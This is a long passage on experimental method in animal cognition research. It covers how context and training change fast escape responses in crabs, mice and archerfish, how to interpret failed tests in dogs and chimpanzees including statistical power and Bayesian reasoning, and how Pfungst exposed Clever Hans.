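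Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. When experimenters gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells, crabs in less preferred shells came out at a lower voltage than those in preferred ones. At the same voltage, crabs in less preferred shells were more likely to come out. Crabs were also less likely to leave when the water carried the smell of a predator.

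The results with different shells might instead arise because shells differ in how easily a crab can get out of them or how much current reaches its body. Those differences can't explain the effect of the predator's smell, because adding a smell changes neither the shell nor the shock. But the smell might make crabs less active in general, instead of making them weigh one danger against another.

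Elwood's laboratory met a similar problem with morphine. Earlier experiments had found that mantis shrimps and crabs given morphine reacted less to electric shock, suggesting that it relieved pain. However, crabs given morphine also reacted less to a moving shadow. Barr and Elwood therefore injected shore crabs with either morphine or salt water and put each crab twenty times in a brightly lit arena with one dark shelter, where they shocked some crabs from each group. Crabs normally hurry into the dark, but in the early trials few of those on morphine entered the shelter, whether or not they received shocks there. They were limp and seemed unable to move. The drug had made them unresponsive to everything, and Barr and Elwood found no sign that it relieved pain. A claim that crabs weigh avoiding shock against avoiding predators needs a similar check that a predator's smell doesn't also suppress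 unrelated behaviour.

Hermit crabs that have received shocks also respond differently to a new shell. They approached it sooner than other crabs did, inspected it less thoroughly and were more likely to move in. This effect is hard to explain as a brief reaction to the shock, since it lasted up to a day, or as a general loss of activity, since the crabs became quicker. Elwood takes such findings as consistent with pain, although he says that nobody has proven that crustaceans feel it. Flexibility is easier to establish, because a crab whose response to a shock depends on its shell, and whose later choices depend on the shock, is doing more than withdrawing from a harmful stimulus.

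### Changing the surroundings or the animal's history

When a dark spot expands overhead, as an approaching predator would, a laboratory mouse usually runs for shelter. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which mice froze instead if there was no shelter or it was too far away. The mice quickly chose between running and freezing, using information they had recently gathered about their surroundings. A researcher who tested mice only in a bare box would see them freeze and might never learn that they can escape to shelter.

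Housing also affects how readily mice escape. Lenzi and colleagues found that mice that had lived alone for two to seven days escaped in 95% of trials. Mice that had lived in a group in a large, enriched pen for at least four weeks escaped in only 58%, and took about two seconds to start, compared with less than a quarter of a second for mice living alone. The difference came from living with other mice rather than from the pen, because mice kept alone in the same kind of pen escaped almost every time.

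The researchers then tested whether mice could learn to ignore the spot. They shut each mouse in the part of the arena beneath the screen and showed it the expanding spot 24 times, once every 40 seconds, with gradually increasing contrast. Afterwards, 59 mice failed to escape in 171 of 177 trials. They also did not freeze or turn towards the shelter. The effect was still there two weeks later, though the researchers tested only four mice at that point.

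These trained mice could see the spot and were still able to escape, though their response to the spot alone would not show this. The same kind of mouse ran from the spot before training, and trained mice still ran from a burst of noise in the same place as often as untrained ones. They also retreated from a live cricket, which was new to them, about as often as other mice did. So the training had not made them fearless, and they had not simply learned that this part of the arena was safe. The crabs that Herberholz and Marquart describe also learn to respond differently to a black screen that moves overhead, but their memory, unlike that of the mice, is closely tied to the place where they learned it.

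Lenzi and colleagues tested whether the mice had just become used to the spot through repetition by letting some of them see it three times and escape before training. These mice had seen the spot more often than the others, so repetition alone should have made them ignore it at least as much. But mice that had escaped in the 12 minutes before training still ran in 13 of 18 trials afterwards, compared with 1 of 30 for mice with no earlier test. Mice that had escaped a day before training ran in 4 of 18. The groups had only six to ten mice each, but the difference between recent escape and no earlier test is large. An experimenter can therefore change the result of training just by testing the animals first.

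### Changing the rule

The conditions in these experiments changed whether an animal used its fast response or which response it used. Each fast response may still be fixed, so that a crayfish can choose whether to flip but not learn to flip differently. A study of archerfish gives reason to doubt that this is true in general.

Archerfish shoot down insects with jets of water. Other fish compete for the fallen prey, so an archerfish has to reach the landing point just as the insect does. It watches the insect's speed, direction and height at the start of the fall, then turns towards where it will land. The turn begins in less than 100 milliseconds, with a movement equivalent to the one the fish uses to escape danger. In an earlier experiment, flies slid across a glass plate and could not fall. The fish still turned towards the points where the flies would have landed, so the physics of falling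 objects seemed to be built into their turns.

Krause, Schulze and Schuster (2025), in *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making*, expected to confirm this. They showed six adult archerfish a moving disc, in place of an insect, on a screen above the tank. Automatic feeders dropped a pellet where a real object with the same initial movement would have landed. As far as the researchers could detect, the fish turned towards this point as accurately and quickly as they did for real falling prey. When the feeders stood elsewhere and dropped the food there, the fish still aimed at the calculated landing point. Without the moving disc, the feeders produced no turns.

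The researchers then changed the rule. The disc moved straight for 116 milliseconds and then veered about 40 degrees to the left, and the food landed about 15 centimetres from where it would have under the old rule. The fish normally started to turn before the disc changed course, so to aim correctly they had to predict the new landing point from the straight part of the path. The right correction depended on where the fish was and how the disc was moving, so adding the same correction to every turn would not have worked.

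At first the fish kept turning towards the old landing points. Their aim gradually shifted, and after more than 1,750 presentations over 55 days they were turning towards the new ones. The researchers analysed the turns in blocks of 60, and a reviewer counted at least six blocks, or 360 turns, before the group had learned the rule. The turns never became slower.

The fish might have learned something simpler than the rule. They might have started their old turn and corrected it when they saw the disc veer, but they aimed just as well when Krause and colleagues made the disc disappear before it veered. Or they might have learned to use the disc's direction as a signal for which feeder to approach. But when the researchers changed the direction so that the new landing point was away from every feeder, the fish turned towards the landing point.

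The fish could also have memorised a separate turn for each situation in training. If so, they should have made predictable errors when the situation changed. Training had used only one height. When the researchers showed the disc at a greater or a smaller height, the first 30 turns at each were already aimed at the right place under the new rule. The fish did not go back to the old rule or turn as if the disc were still at the training height. They also aimed correctly from the start at a disc more than three times as wide, and at one that moved more slowly than any in training. This is strong evidence that they had learned a general relation between movement and landing point.

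Krause and colleagues next introduced a triangle that followed the old rule, while the disc kept to the new one. The fish initially treated the triangle like the disc. After about 800 turns towards triangles, they aimed at the old landing point for a triangle and the new one for a disc. To check whether individual fish had learned both rules, or whether some responded only to discs and others only to triangles, the researchers looked at the three fish that had made the most turns. Each of them used both rules correctly.

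The fish did not need to know in advance which rule would apply. In one test, they saw a cross for two seconds before it turned into either a disc or a triangle, just as it began to move. In less than a tenth of a second, they took in the object's shape, speed, direction and height and turned correctly according to the rule for that shape.

A fast response therefore need not be simple. But an experimenter who had stopped after the first few blocks of training would have reported that the turn was fixed. Krause and colleagues contrast the archerfish with male hoverflies, which turn to intercept a passing female as if every female were of typical size and speed. When experimenters showed the males other objects, they made exactly the errors that this shortcut predicts. The archerfish also made predictable errors when the rule first changed, so such errors are not evidence that an animal cannot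 learn. Researchers would need to give hoverflies comparable training to find out whether their turn is more rigid.

One reviewer of the archerfish paper mentioned a similar result with honeybees. Geraniol, a component of one of their pheromones, attracts bees immediately, and the response seems built in. Yet bees can learn to associate its smell with an electric shock, and then they avoid it and extend their stings.

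### How fast is the archerfish's turn?

One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published alongside the paper by Krause and colleagues, challenged the claim that the fish could decide in as little as 40 milliseconds. The reviewer cited two earlier studies that put the reaction time at 60 to 70 milliseconds and at about 75, and argued that typical times were longer still. The reviewer said that if the fish took longer than the paper claimed, the turn might not be like a reflex at all. The reviewer also objected that the disc jumped about 15 millimetres between frames, which is not how a real insect moves.

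Krause and colleagues replied that 40 milliseconds was the minimum and that their argument did not depend on it. They said the turn would still be very fast if the minimum were 100 milliseconds, and they added a graph showing that its accuracy did not depend on how long the fish took. On the jumping image, they cited their comparison of on-screen and real falling prey, which had found no difference in the accuracy, timing or form of the turns. The reviewer later wrote that the revised paper met the necessary standards, although some issues could still be clearer.

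The researchers have the better argument about flexibility. Even if the fish take 75 milliseconds to start a turn, they choose between two rules in far less time than the 600 milliseconds that Hardwick's participants needed to overcome a habit. The exact figure matters more for Krause and colleagues' suggestion that such a fast decision can involve only a small part of the brain, which becomes less certain if the signal has twice as long to travel.

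Another reviewer asked how much the six fish differed. Krause and colleagues answered that a single fish would be enough to show that the decision can change, and that they did not know whether some fish had learned faster than others. This is a fair defence of a claim about what archerfish can do, but it leaves open how many would learn the new rule and whether they ever learn one like it in the wild.

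### When extra time makes no difference

The accuracy of the archerfish's turns was almost unrelated to how long the fish took to start them. Differences in timing accounted for no more than half a percent of the variation in the size of their errors. The archerfish show that an animal can have more than one way to respond even when its accuracy barely varies with response time.

In the invented example, accuracy depends on F, the share of trials in which deliberate control is ready. If the participant has no deliberate control over the task, F is always 0 and accuracy stays at 5%. Accuracy also stays at 5% if deliberate control exists but needs longer than the longest preparation time in the experiment. If deliberate control is ready even at the shortest preparation time, accuracy stays at 95%. If the experimenter never changes the keys, the habit and deliberate control choose the same key,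 so the participant scores well at every preparation time and the experimenter cannot tell from the curve which one was responsible.

A flat curve shows only that extra time did not improve performance on that task, within the range tested. Sometimes the fast process already does all the task requires. Krause and colleagues cite experiments in which rats could identify odours after a single sniff, which takes about 300 milliseconds, and more time did not help them with either simple or complex discriminations.

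Time pressure can also have opposing effects that cancel out. Rafei's participants were more likely to do nothing when rushed, which hid some of the habitual responses that time pressure would otherwise have revealed. A single accuracy score can conceal this, so it is better to count correct responses, old responses, other errors and failures to respond separately.

The interpretation also depends on who decides how long the subject takes. A forced-response experiment assigns the time at random, but the archerfish chose when to turn and may have taken longer when the turn was harder. If so, the extra time could have helped them without making their slower turns more accurate than their faster ones. The same caution applies when an AI model's score stays level as its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write, increases.

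An experimenter who gets a flat curve can test shorter and longer times and include trials in which the habitual response is wrong. If the curve stays flat and low, it becomes more likely that the subject lacks the ability, provided the subject understood the task and was trying to do it.

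## Deciding what a failure shows

An animal may fail a test because it lacks the ability, doesn't understand what to do, or doesn't want to do it. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that the evidence then available showed no differences in intelligence between vertebrate species, since something in the test could always explain why one species had done worse than another. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reject that conclusion because of later work with birds, but agree with him that it is often impossible to tell why an animal failed.

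### Six questions about a failed test

Asking about the possible obstacles one at a time can at least rule some of them out. A sensible order is:

1. Could the animal perceive everything the task depended on?
2. Did it want the reward?
3. Could its body do what the test required?
4. Was it afraid or distracted?
5. Did it have the experience that the test took for granted?
6. Was the sample large enough to reveal the ability?

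Sample size comes last because a larger sample doesn't fix the other problems. For example, animals that can't see the stimulus will fail whether you test five or a hundred.

Experimenters can easily miss problems of perception when their senses differ from the animal's. Many fish see ultraviolet light and use ultraviolet colours to choose mates. People can't see these colours and tend to leave them out of experiments. Schweinfurth and Frommen (2024) point out in *Beyond the null* that fish may then seem not to use visual signals because the experimenters have shown them only part of the signal.

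A food reward may mean little to an animal that is full or dislikes the food. Making an animal want the food more can also worsen its performance, because an animal that wants the food too much pays less attention and acts on impulse. In one experiment, two hundred pheasant chicks tried three foraging tasks meant to measure problem-solving, and the chicks that did well in one task did not consistently do well in the others. Bastos and Taylor take this as a sign that the tasks had mainly measured motivation, although tasks that drew on unrelated skills would give the same result.

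Sometimes an animal fails a task because the required movement is difficult. In the trap-tube problem, the animal has to use a tool to get food out of a tube without losing it in a trap in the tube's floor. Apes learned much faster when the experimenters let them pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. They also passed a control in which the experimenters turned the tube upside down so that the trap no longer mattered. An ape that had only learned to avoid the trap would have kept avoiding it.

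Fear and distraction depend on details that a published report may barely mention. Crows and ravens are more likely to take part in a task, and to succeed at it, with an experimenter they know. Yet Montagu's harrier chicks became less stressed when researchers switched experimenters partway through a study. Letting animals get used to the equipment usually helps, but it can remove the behaviour under study. Cichlid fish attack their mirror image less as they get used to the set-up, perhaps because the image never hurts them. A researcher who waits too long may therefore conclude that the fish aren't aggressive.

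An animal's emotional state can be hard to separate from its performance. In *Horses’ (Equus caballus) Ability to Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks*, Rørvang, Ničová and colleagues (2021) tested whether 39 Icelandic horses could find hidden objects. They found that performance was associated with frustration behaviour and heart rate. Frustration may have caused the horses' failures or resulted from them.

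Lack of experience explains at least one failure well. A large study compared self-control in 36 species, partly by letting animals find food repeatedly in one place and then moving it to another while they watched. Going back to the old place counted as a failure of self-control. New Caledonian crows did badly at this task, but the experimenter moved the food by hand, and these crows had no practice in following human hands. After training in which they watched a hand put food in a container among many other hand movements, they did about as well as the great apes. The training taught them to follow hands, which is an auxiliary demand, but not to resist going back to the old place.

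Researchers can address several of these questions at once by adding a *positive control*, a task that the animals should pass if the set-up works. One study tested the belief that magpies are attracted to shiny objects and found no sign of this attraction in captivity or in the wild. The birds did pay attention to the objects, though, and readily picked up food lying next to them. Since they could see and reach what was there and were willing to approach it, their lack of interest in the objects is good evidence that shininess doesn't attract them.

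### Dogs and the moving container

*Object permanence* is the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. In a *visible displacement* test, a dog watches a toy disappear behind a screen and then has to find it. In an *invisible displacement* test, the experimenter puts the toy in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the toy there and shows the dog the empty container. The dog never sees the toy itself go behind the screen, so it has to work out where the toy is.

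Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, use the dogs as an example of under-attribution. In their account, dogs did badly on invisible displacements, and early studies concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the toy.

In 1992, Gagnon and Doré reported that dogs could solve invisible displacement problems. In *Search behavior of dogs (Canis familiaris) in invisible displacement problems* (1993), they examined why dogs made more errors in these tests than in visible displacement tests, and attributed the difference partly to the longer and more complicated series of events that the dogs had to remember. About a decade later, other researchers questioned whether the dogs had solved the problem at all. They thought the dogs might have taken cues from the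 container and the experimenter's position.

At that point the worry was that the container made the test too easy. Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, found that it could also make a test harder. Dogs did worse when the experimenter used such a device in *visible* displacement tests, where they had nothing to work out, so the container itself was an obstacle.

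Whether a dog finds an object hidden in a container is weak evidence about whether it has object permanence, so researchers needed a better test. In one version, they put the object in a container and then rotated the apparatus. A dog could still pass by watching the right container, so the researchers added a delay before the search, during which they either blocked the dog's view or turned off the lights. The delay made some dogs much less accurate but didn't affect others. The unaffected dogs had probably kept track of the hidden object, though the less accurate dogs may have had the same ability and a worse memory.

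Zentall and Pattison (2016) conclude in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* that dogs can understand invisible displacements and remember the result for a considerable time. They also found evidence of object permanence by testing for surprise, as psychologists did with infants and floating objects. This evidence is useful because the dogs don't have to search, so a distracting container can't send them to the wrong place.

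Bastos and Taylor are more willing to treat failures at invisible displacement as real. They note that several mammals pass the visible test and fail the invisible one, and suggest using the visible test as a baseline, because an animal that passes it must have understood the basic task and wanted the reward. The argument is good, but Müller's finding limits it. If the visible test involves no container, we can't infer from a pass whether a container would distract the animal. A proper baseline has to include every auxiliary demand of the main test and leave out only the step that requires the ability.

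### Chimpanzees that beg and chimpanzees that compete

For years, chimpanzees did badly on tests of whether they understand what others can see. Povinelli and Eddy (1996), in *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, reported 15 studies of six or seven young chimpanzees, along with preschool children. The chimpanzees could beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. They chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had her back turned. But when one person had a bucket over her head, they begged from her as readily as from the other.

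The chimpanzees also followed people's gaze without prompting, yet seemed not to connect gaze with attention. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that there was little evidence that young chimpanzees understand seeing as a mental event. But they wrote that older chimpanzees might do better, or that chimpanzees might judge attention by signs other than the eyes. The remaining possibility was that only humans understand seeing in this way.

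Testing children was a sensible check on the method. Psychologists already knew roughly when children come to understand seeing, so Povinelli and Eddy could predict how well children of different ages would do. But a test that works for children may still require something chimpanzees can't do. Children are used to asking adults for things, and adults usually want to help them.

Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) describe how two of them came to suspect this difference. Nearly all the negative results came from tasks in which a chimpanzee had to communicate cooperatively with a human, for example by requesting food or interpreting a pointing gesture. But in the wild, many of the hints that chimpanzees might understand other minds involved competition with other chimpanzees. So the researchers had chimpanzees compete for food.

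In Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food. The dominant took virtually all the food it could see and reach easily. But subordinates often got food when they had the better view, such as when only they could see a piece. They might have done this by watching which way the dominant went and taking the other piece. So in some experiments, Hare and colleagues gave the subordinate a small head start, which forced it to choose before the dominant entered. The subordinates still tended to go for the food the dominant could not see.

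Besides adding competition, the new tests replaced the humans in the begging tests with chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees being tested no longer had to choose between two people. Some evidence suggests that the choice itself was a difficulty. *Japanese Macaques’ (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective* reports that studies of primates' spontaneous behaviour have found that they distinguish a person with open eyes from one with closed eyes. Chimpanzees do so in their begging gestures and calls. A chimpanzee may therefore notice whether a person is looking and still fail to use this when it has to pick one of two people.

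The competition test has its own auxiliary demands. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, again found that subordinates preferred food that the dominant could not see, but only in some arrangements of the space. They suggest that the arrangement affects how intense the competition is, and so which strategy the chimpanzees use. Someone who had run the test only in the other arrangements would have recorded another failure.

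### What the chimpanzees understand about seeing

Researchers still disagree about what the competition results show. Schweinfurth and Frommen call the earlier verdict on chimpanzees a false negative and say it is now well established that chimpanzees can attribute mental states to others in the right setting. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025) likewise interprets the competition experiment as showing that chimpanzees can take into account what another individual sees. Povinelli, by contrast, wrote in 2020 that his earlier optimism about using experiments to demonstrate higher-order thinking in animals needed "considerable dampening".

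One rival explanation was that subordinates avoid any food a dominant has looked at, as if the look had spoiled it. Kaminski and colleagues tested this with a game described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which contained food. Both had seen the experimenter hide one piece, but only the subject had seen where the other went. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the piece they had both seen, which the competitor had probably taken. When the subject chose first, it had no reason to avoid that piece. A chimpanzee that thought a rival's look had spoiled the food would have avoided it whether choosing first or second.

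Another explanation is harder to rule out. A chimpanzee may have learned that rivals go for food when there is a clear line between their eyes and the food. It could then do everything that Hare and colleagues observed without knowing that the rival *sees*. Defenders of the richer interpretation reply that chimpanzees would need implausibly many such rules to behave as they did in all the experiments. Critics would prefer an experiment in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

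Such an experiment has been proposed. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles and finds that it can see through only one. Two people then put the goggles on, and the chimpanzee chooses which of them to beg from. It has never watched anyone else wearing the goggles, so it can't have learned how people in each pair behave. It can choose correctly only by applying its own experience of seeing to someone else. Chimpanzees failed an early version that used buckets with see-through or opaque visors. But this test uses the begging set-up again, so the failure is open to the objection that prompted the competition experiments.

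Chimpanzees might also understand *what* others see without understanding *how* it looks to them. In *Differing views*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) had chimpanzees compete for two food sticks of equal size, one of which looked bigger to the competitor. The competitor chose first, in private, so the subject did better by avoiding that stick. Both chimpanzees and six-year-old children chose it less often than when there was no competitor. Without a competitor, children chose at random, but chimpanzees preferred that stick. The chimpanzees may therefore have expected the competitor to share their preference, without considering how the sticks looked from the other side.

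*Vicarious representation*, a paper on social cognition, finds agreement only that chimpanzees have a theory of mind on some definitions of the term and lack it on others. The competition experiments give strong evidence that chimpanzees can use information about what a rival has in view, so anyone who concluded from the begging tests that they can't was mistaken. But Povinelli and Eddy's main claim was about whether chimpanzees understand seeing as a mental event, and neither the failures at begging nor the successes in competition settle that.

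### Too few animals to tell

A failure may also be statistical, meaning that a study didn't find a significant result. Researchers call a result *significant* if chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, usually with a probability below 5%. A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size.

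Suppose an ape has to choose which of two cups contains food, and apes with the ability choose correctly 70% of the time. With ten choices, an ape has to get nine right to score significantly better than guessing. An ape that is right 70% of the time will manage this in only about 15% of tests, so the experiment will miss a real ability about 85% of the time. With forty choices, the ape needs 26 right and will reach this score about 81% of the time. A claim about a species also requires testing more animals, because extra choices by one ape don't show what other apes can do.

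Studies of animal behaviour are often small. Schweinfurth and Frommen cite a review that found only 10 to 20% of studies in the field had more than 80% power. Boesch (2020) raises a different objection to Povinelli's 2000 book on chimpanzee cognition, asking whether it describes chimpanzees or only "seven captive orphan chimpanzees in a peer group". More trials with those seven would have increased the study's power but would not have shown whether the findings apply to other chimpanzees.

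Researchers often report non-significant results as if they showed no effect. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined 283 articles that stated a non-significant result in the title or abstract. Of the 44 titles that stated one, 37 (84%) presented it as no effect. One of the 37 included the claim that marmosets evaluate how people treat each other "But Japanese Monkeys … Do Not". A more cautious title, about a different ability, used the phrase "limited evidence".

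The wording often became stronger in the abstract. Of 119 results that the articles had correctly described as non-significant in the results section, 67 became "no effect" in the abstract. Some of this may be shorthand, since a specialist may read "there was no difference" as "no significant difference", though Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how readers take such phrases. They also found that most authors hedged when they said what a result meant for a broader claim. But more people see a title than read the hedges, and a reader from outside the field will take "do not" literally.

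Researchers who want to show that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, can use an *equivalence test*. They decide on the smallest effect that would interest them, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Suppose they would care about an ape that chooses the right cup at least 60% of the time. A score of five out of ten doesn't rule this out, because an ape with a true rate of 60% would do that badly or worse more than a third of the time. They can rule it out if the ape gets 100 out of 200, since an ape with a 60% rate would score that low in fewer than one test in 300. Both scores are 50%, but only the second is good evidence that the ape was guessing, or close to it.

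### What one failure and three failures are worth

Even a large, clean study may have an obstacle that nobody noticed. Bayesian reasoning can allow for this by comparing how likely the animal would be to fail if it had the ability with how likely it would be to fail if it didn't. The following numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 animals, half have some ability. Animals with the ability fail the test 40% of the time, for reasons such as fear or distraction. Animals without it fail 95% of the time and pass the rest of the time by luck. If each animal is tested once, 400 competent animals and 950 incompetent ones fail. A failure therefore lowers the chance that an animal is competent from 50% to about 30% (400 in 1,350).

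Now suppose the animals that failed take two more tests, and each test has its own, unrelated obstacle. After the third test, 64 competent animals and about 857 incompetent ones have failed every time, so an animal with three failures has about a 7% chance of being competent.

If one hidden cause affects all three tests, the later failures add almost no evidence about competence. Perhaps 400 of the competent animals are afraid of the experimenter, who is present each time. All 400 will fail all three tests, so the probability that an animal with three failures is competent is still close to 30%.

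Counting failures is therefore a poor guide. Failures in studies that use the same few chimpanzees and the same begging gesture are closer to failures with a shared cause than to independent ones. Tests of squirrel monkeys were more varied. When an experimenter reveals that one of two cups is empty, an animal can infer that the food is in the other. Some capuchin monkeys do this, but squirrel monkeys failed whether the clue was visual or audible. Poor eyesight or poor hearing alone can't explain both failures, though a shared problem such as a dislike of the cups still could.

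Improving the test can be worth more than repeating it. Suppose that good baselines and positive controls reduce the failure rate of competent animals from 40% to 10%. A single failure then lowers the probability of competence from 50% to just under 10%, almost as far as three independent failures on the original test would.

Nobody knows these percentages exactly for a real test, and the conclusion also depends on how likely the ability seemed beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure of the ability would still be 79% sure after one failure of the original test. But writing the numbers down makes people say how often they think a competent animal would fail, which is usually what they disagree about.

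### Redesigning until something works

The dogs, crows and chimpanzees all did better once someone changed the test, but a failure can also mean that the animal lacks the ability. Even an animal without the ability will pass eventually if researchers try enough designs. With the 5% rate of lucky passes from the example, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests, and a 64% chance with twenty.

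Suppose an animal fails nine designs and passes the tenth. A reader who began at even odds and hears only about the tenth should now think the animal is about 92% likely to be competent. If the ten designs were equally good and had unrelated obstacles, a reader who knows about all of them should put the figure below 1%. The researchers may reply that the first nine designs shared an obstacle that the tenth removed. If that obstacle was the only thing that made competent animals fail, the figure goes back up to about 93%.

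Which reading is right depends on whether the tenth design removed an obstacle, and researchers can test this by running the old and new designs again with new animals. If it did, the animals should pass the new design and fail the old one again, while a lucky pass probably won't recur. Hare and colleagues were in a strong position because they had reason to expect, from how chimpanzees live, that competition would help, and because they ran a series of experiments, including one that ruled out the most obvious rival explanation.

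Howard and Barron (2024), in *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, argue that researchers should look for limits as deliberately as they look for abilities. Researchers have mostly asked which tasks animals can do. They consider it just as important to know what animals can't do, in order to understand how animal intelligence varies and how it evolved. Testing the theory that social life makes animals clever, for instance, requires species that lack the relevant abilities as well as species that have them.

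They identify three problems that have discouraged researchers and argue that all can be solved: null results don't by themselves justify confidence in a limit, a failure may come from the design of the experiment, and journals prefer positive, exciting findings.

For the statistical problem, Bastos and Taylor recommend Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish between evidence that an effect is absent and a lack of data. For problems of design, they recommend baseline tasks and a closer look at *how* animals fail. For example, pigeons that have learned to put numbers in order are quicker and more accurate when the numbers are far apart, which suggests that they represent numbers along a scale. A limit is more convincing if errors increase as the task demands more of the ability and everything else stays the same, because a frightened or bored animal has no particular reason to fail in that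 pattern.

Publishing failures is more contentious. Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) surveyed 210 researchers for *The hidden side of animal cognition research* and found that studies often went unpublished because the results were negative or inconclusive, or because they questioned a favoured theory. Schweinfurth and Frommen nevertheless want academic journals to publish only negative findings that are likely to be true. They worry that unreliable findings would clutter the literature and mislead people, so they would send these to specialised journals or online platforms. That worry is reasonable, but readers can't judge a design that succeeded on the tenth attempt without knowing that nine others failed. Researchers who report a success should at least list the versions that failed, even if the details appear elsewhere.

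Before they begin, the same researchers should choose a rule for when to stop. They can list the obstacles they consider plausible, design a test that removes each one, and decide how many animals and trials they need to detect the smallest effect of interest. They can reasonably stop and report a limit if, in several designs that don't share an obvious obstacle, the animals pass a baseline task with the same demands apart from the ability itself, but fail when the task requires the ability. The limit applies to animals with that background, tested in those ways. Anyone who then wants another redesign should name an obstacle that the earlier tests left in place and predict that the animals will succeed without it.

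A rule like this will sometimes stop researchers too early. According to Schweinfurth and Frommen, many years of work produced no convincing evidence that non-human primates understand false beliefs, until experimenters showed apes a person in an ape costume. A team following the rule might well have given up before then. But the costume would have been a good reason to start again, because the apes may not have cared what happened in the earlier tests, and the costume addressed that specific weakness.

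## Checking that a success shows the ability claimed

An animal can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. It may be lucky, or it may have found another way to get the right answer, which works until someone changes the test. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic in front of thousands of people, including zoologists and professional animal trainers. Experimenters took weeks to find out how he was getting the answers.

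### How Pfungst exposed Clever Hans

Hans belonged to von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had taught him with counting frames and number cards. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof, and seemed able to add, spell, use a calendar and recognise musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so few people could believe that his owner was signalling to him. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no tricks. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, although the commission had not tried to answer that question.

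*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes Pfungst's experiments with the psychologist Carl Stumpf on the horse Hans. Pfungst first showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see. He alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the number, so that tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% when nobody did. To test addition, Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the total.

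This control removed every cue that depended on somebody knowing the answer, including any that Pfungst had not thought of. This mattered because Stumpf had been expecting some kind of unconscious whispering and did not believe that a horse could see movements that a circus manager had missed.

The next controls narrowed down the cue. Hans did just as well when Pfungst asked him nothing, even silently, so the cue had to come while he was tapping. Hans then wore large blinders. He was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in all of these trials, so discomfort from them does not explain the failures. To check for sound cues, people stayed silent while he tapped, which made no difference, or shouted "Wrong!", which hardly ever stopped him.

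An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse, Hans, had peered round them. He gave the right answer in 72% of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it look as if he did not need to see anyone to answer correctly.

Pfungst watched von Osten and discovered that von Osten leaned forward slightly after asking a question and jerked his head up very slightly when Hans reached the right number. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he leaned forward, Hans started tapping, whether or not he had asked a question. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Later, in the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse and tapped while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two of them made similar movements, usually of less than a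 millimetre, and almost none noticed.

Hans's errors fitted this explanation too. He was often off by one tap, as he would be if the questioner's head moved slightly early or late. He also had trouble with the number 1 when Pfungst was the questioner, though it should be the easiest number for a horse that can count. He got it right in 49% of Pfungst's earlier tests and 92% of the later ones. Pfungst had become better at giving the signal, while Hans's results with von Osten had not changed.

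Pfungst found seven reports of Hans being right when the questioner was mistaken, which seemed to favour the horse. These anecdotes, picked out from months of performances, are much weaker evidence than the 31 sums that Hans attempted without help. In one of them, a count who expected 5, 8 and 3 to make 10 was annoyed when Hans kept tapping until he reached 16. Pfungst thought that in most of the seven cases the questioner had made two mistakes that cancelled out, one in the answer and one in the timing of the movement, but he admitted that he had too little information to explain the count's case.

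### Morgan's canon

Anyone who followed *Morgan's canon*, a rule the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894, would have doubted Hans from the start. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) quote the rule in *Position*, a paper on what AI researchers can learn from animal experiments. Under the canon, we may never attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". In practice, researchers often prefer to explain an animal's success by associative learning, in which the animal learns that two things go together or that an action brings a reward.

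The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that this default also leads to errors. He coined the word *anthropodenial* for refusing in advance to accept that animals share characteristics with us. When closely related species behave alike, he argued, explaining the behaviour by similar mental processes takes fewer evolutionary assumptions than explaining it by different ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also considered the charge of anthropomorphism meaningless unless it came with a precise criticism of the hypothesis. His evolutionary argument is strongest for chimpanzees. It gives little support to the claim that a horse can do arithmetic, and none to claims about language models, which share no ancestors with us.

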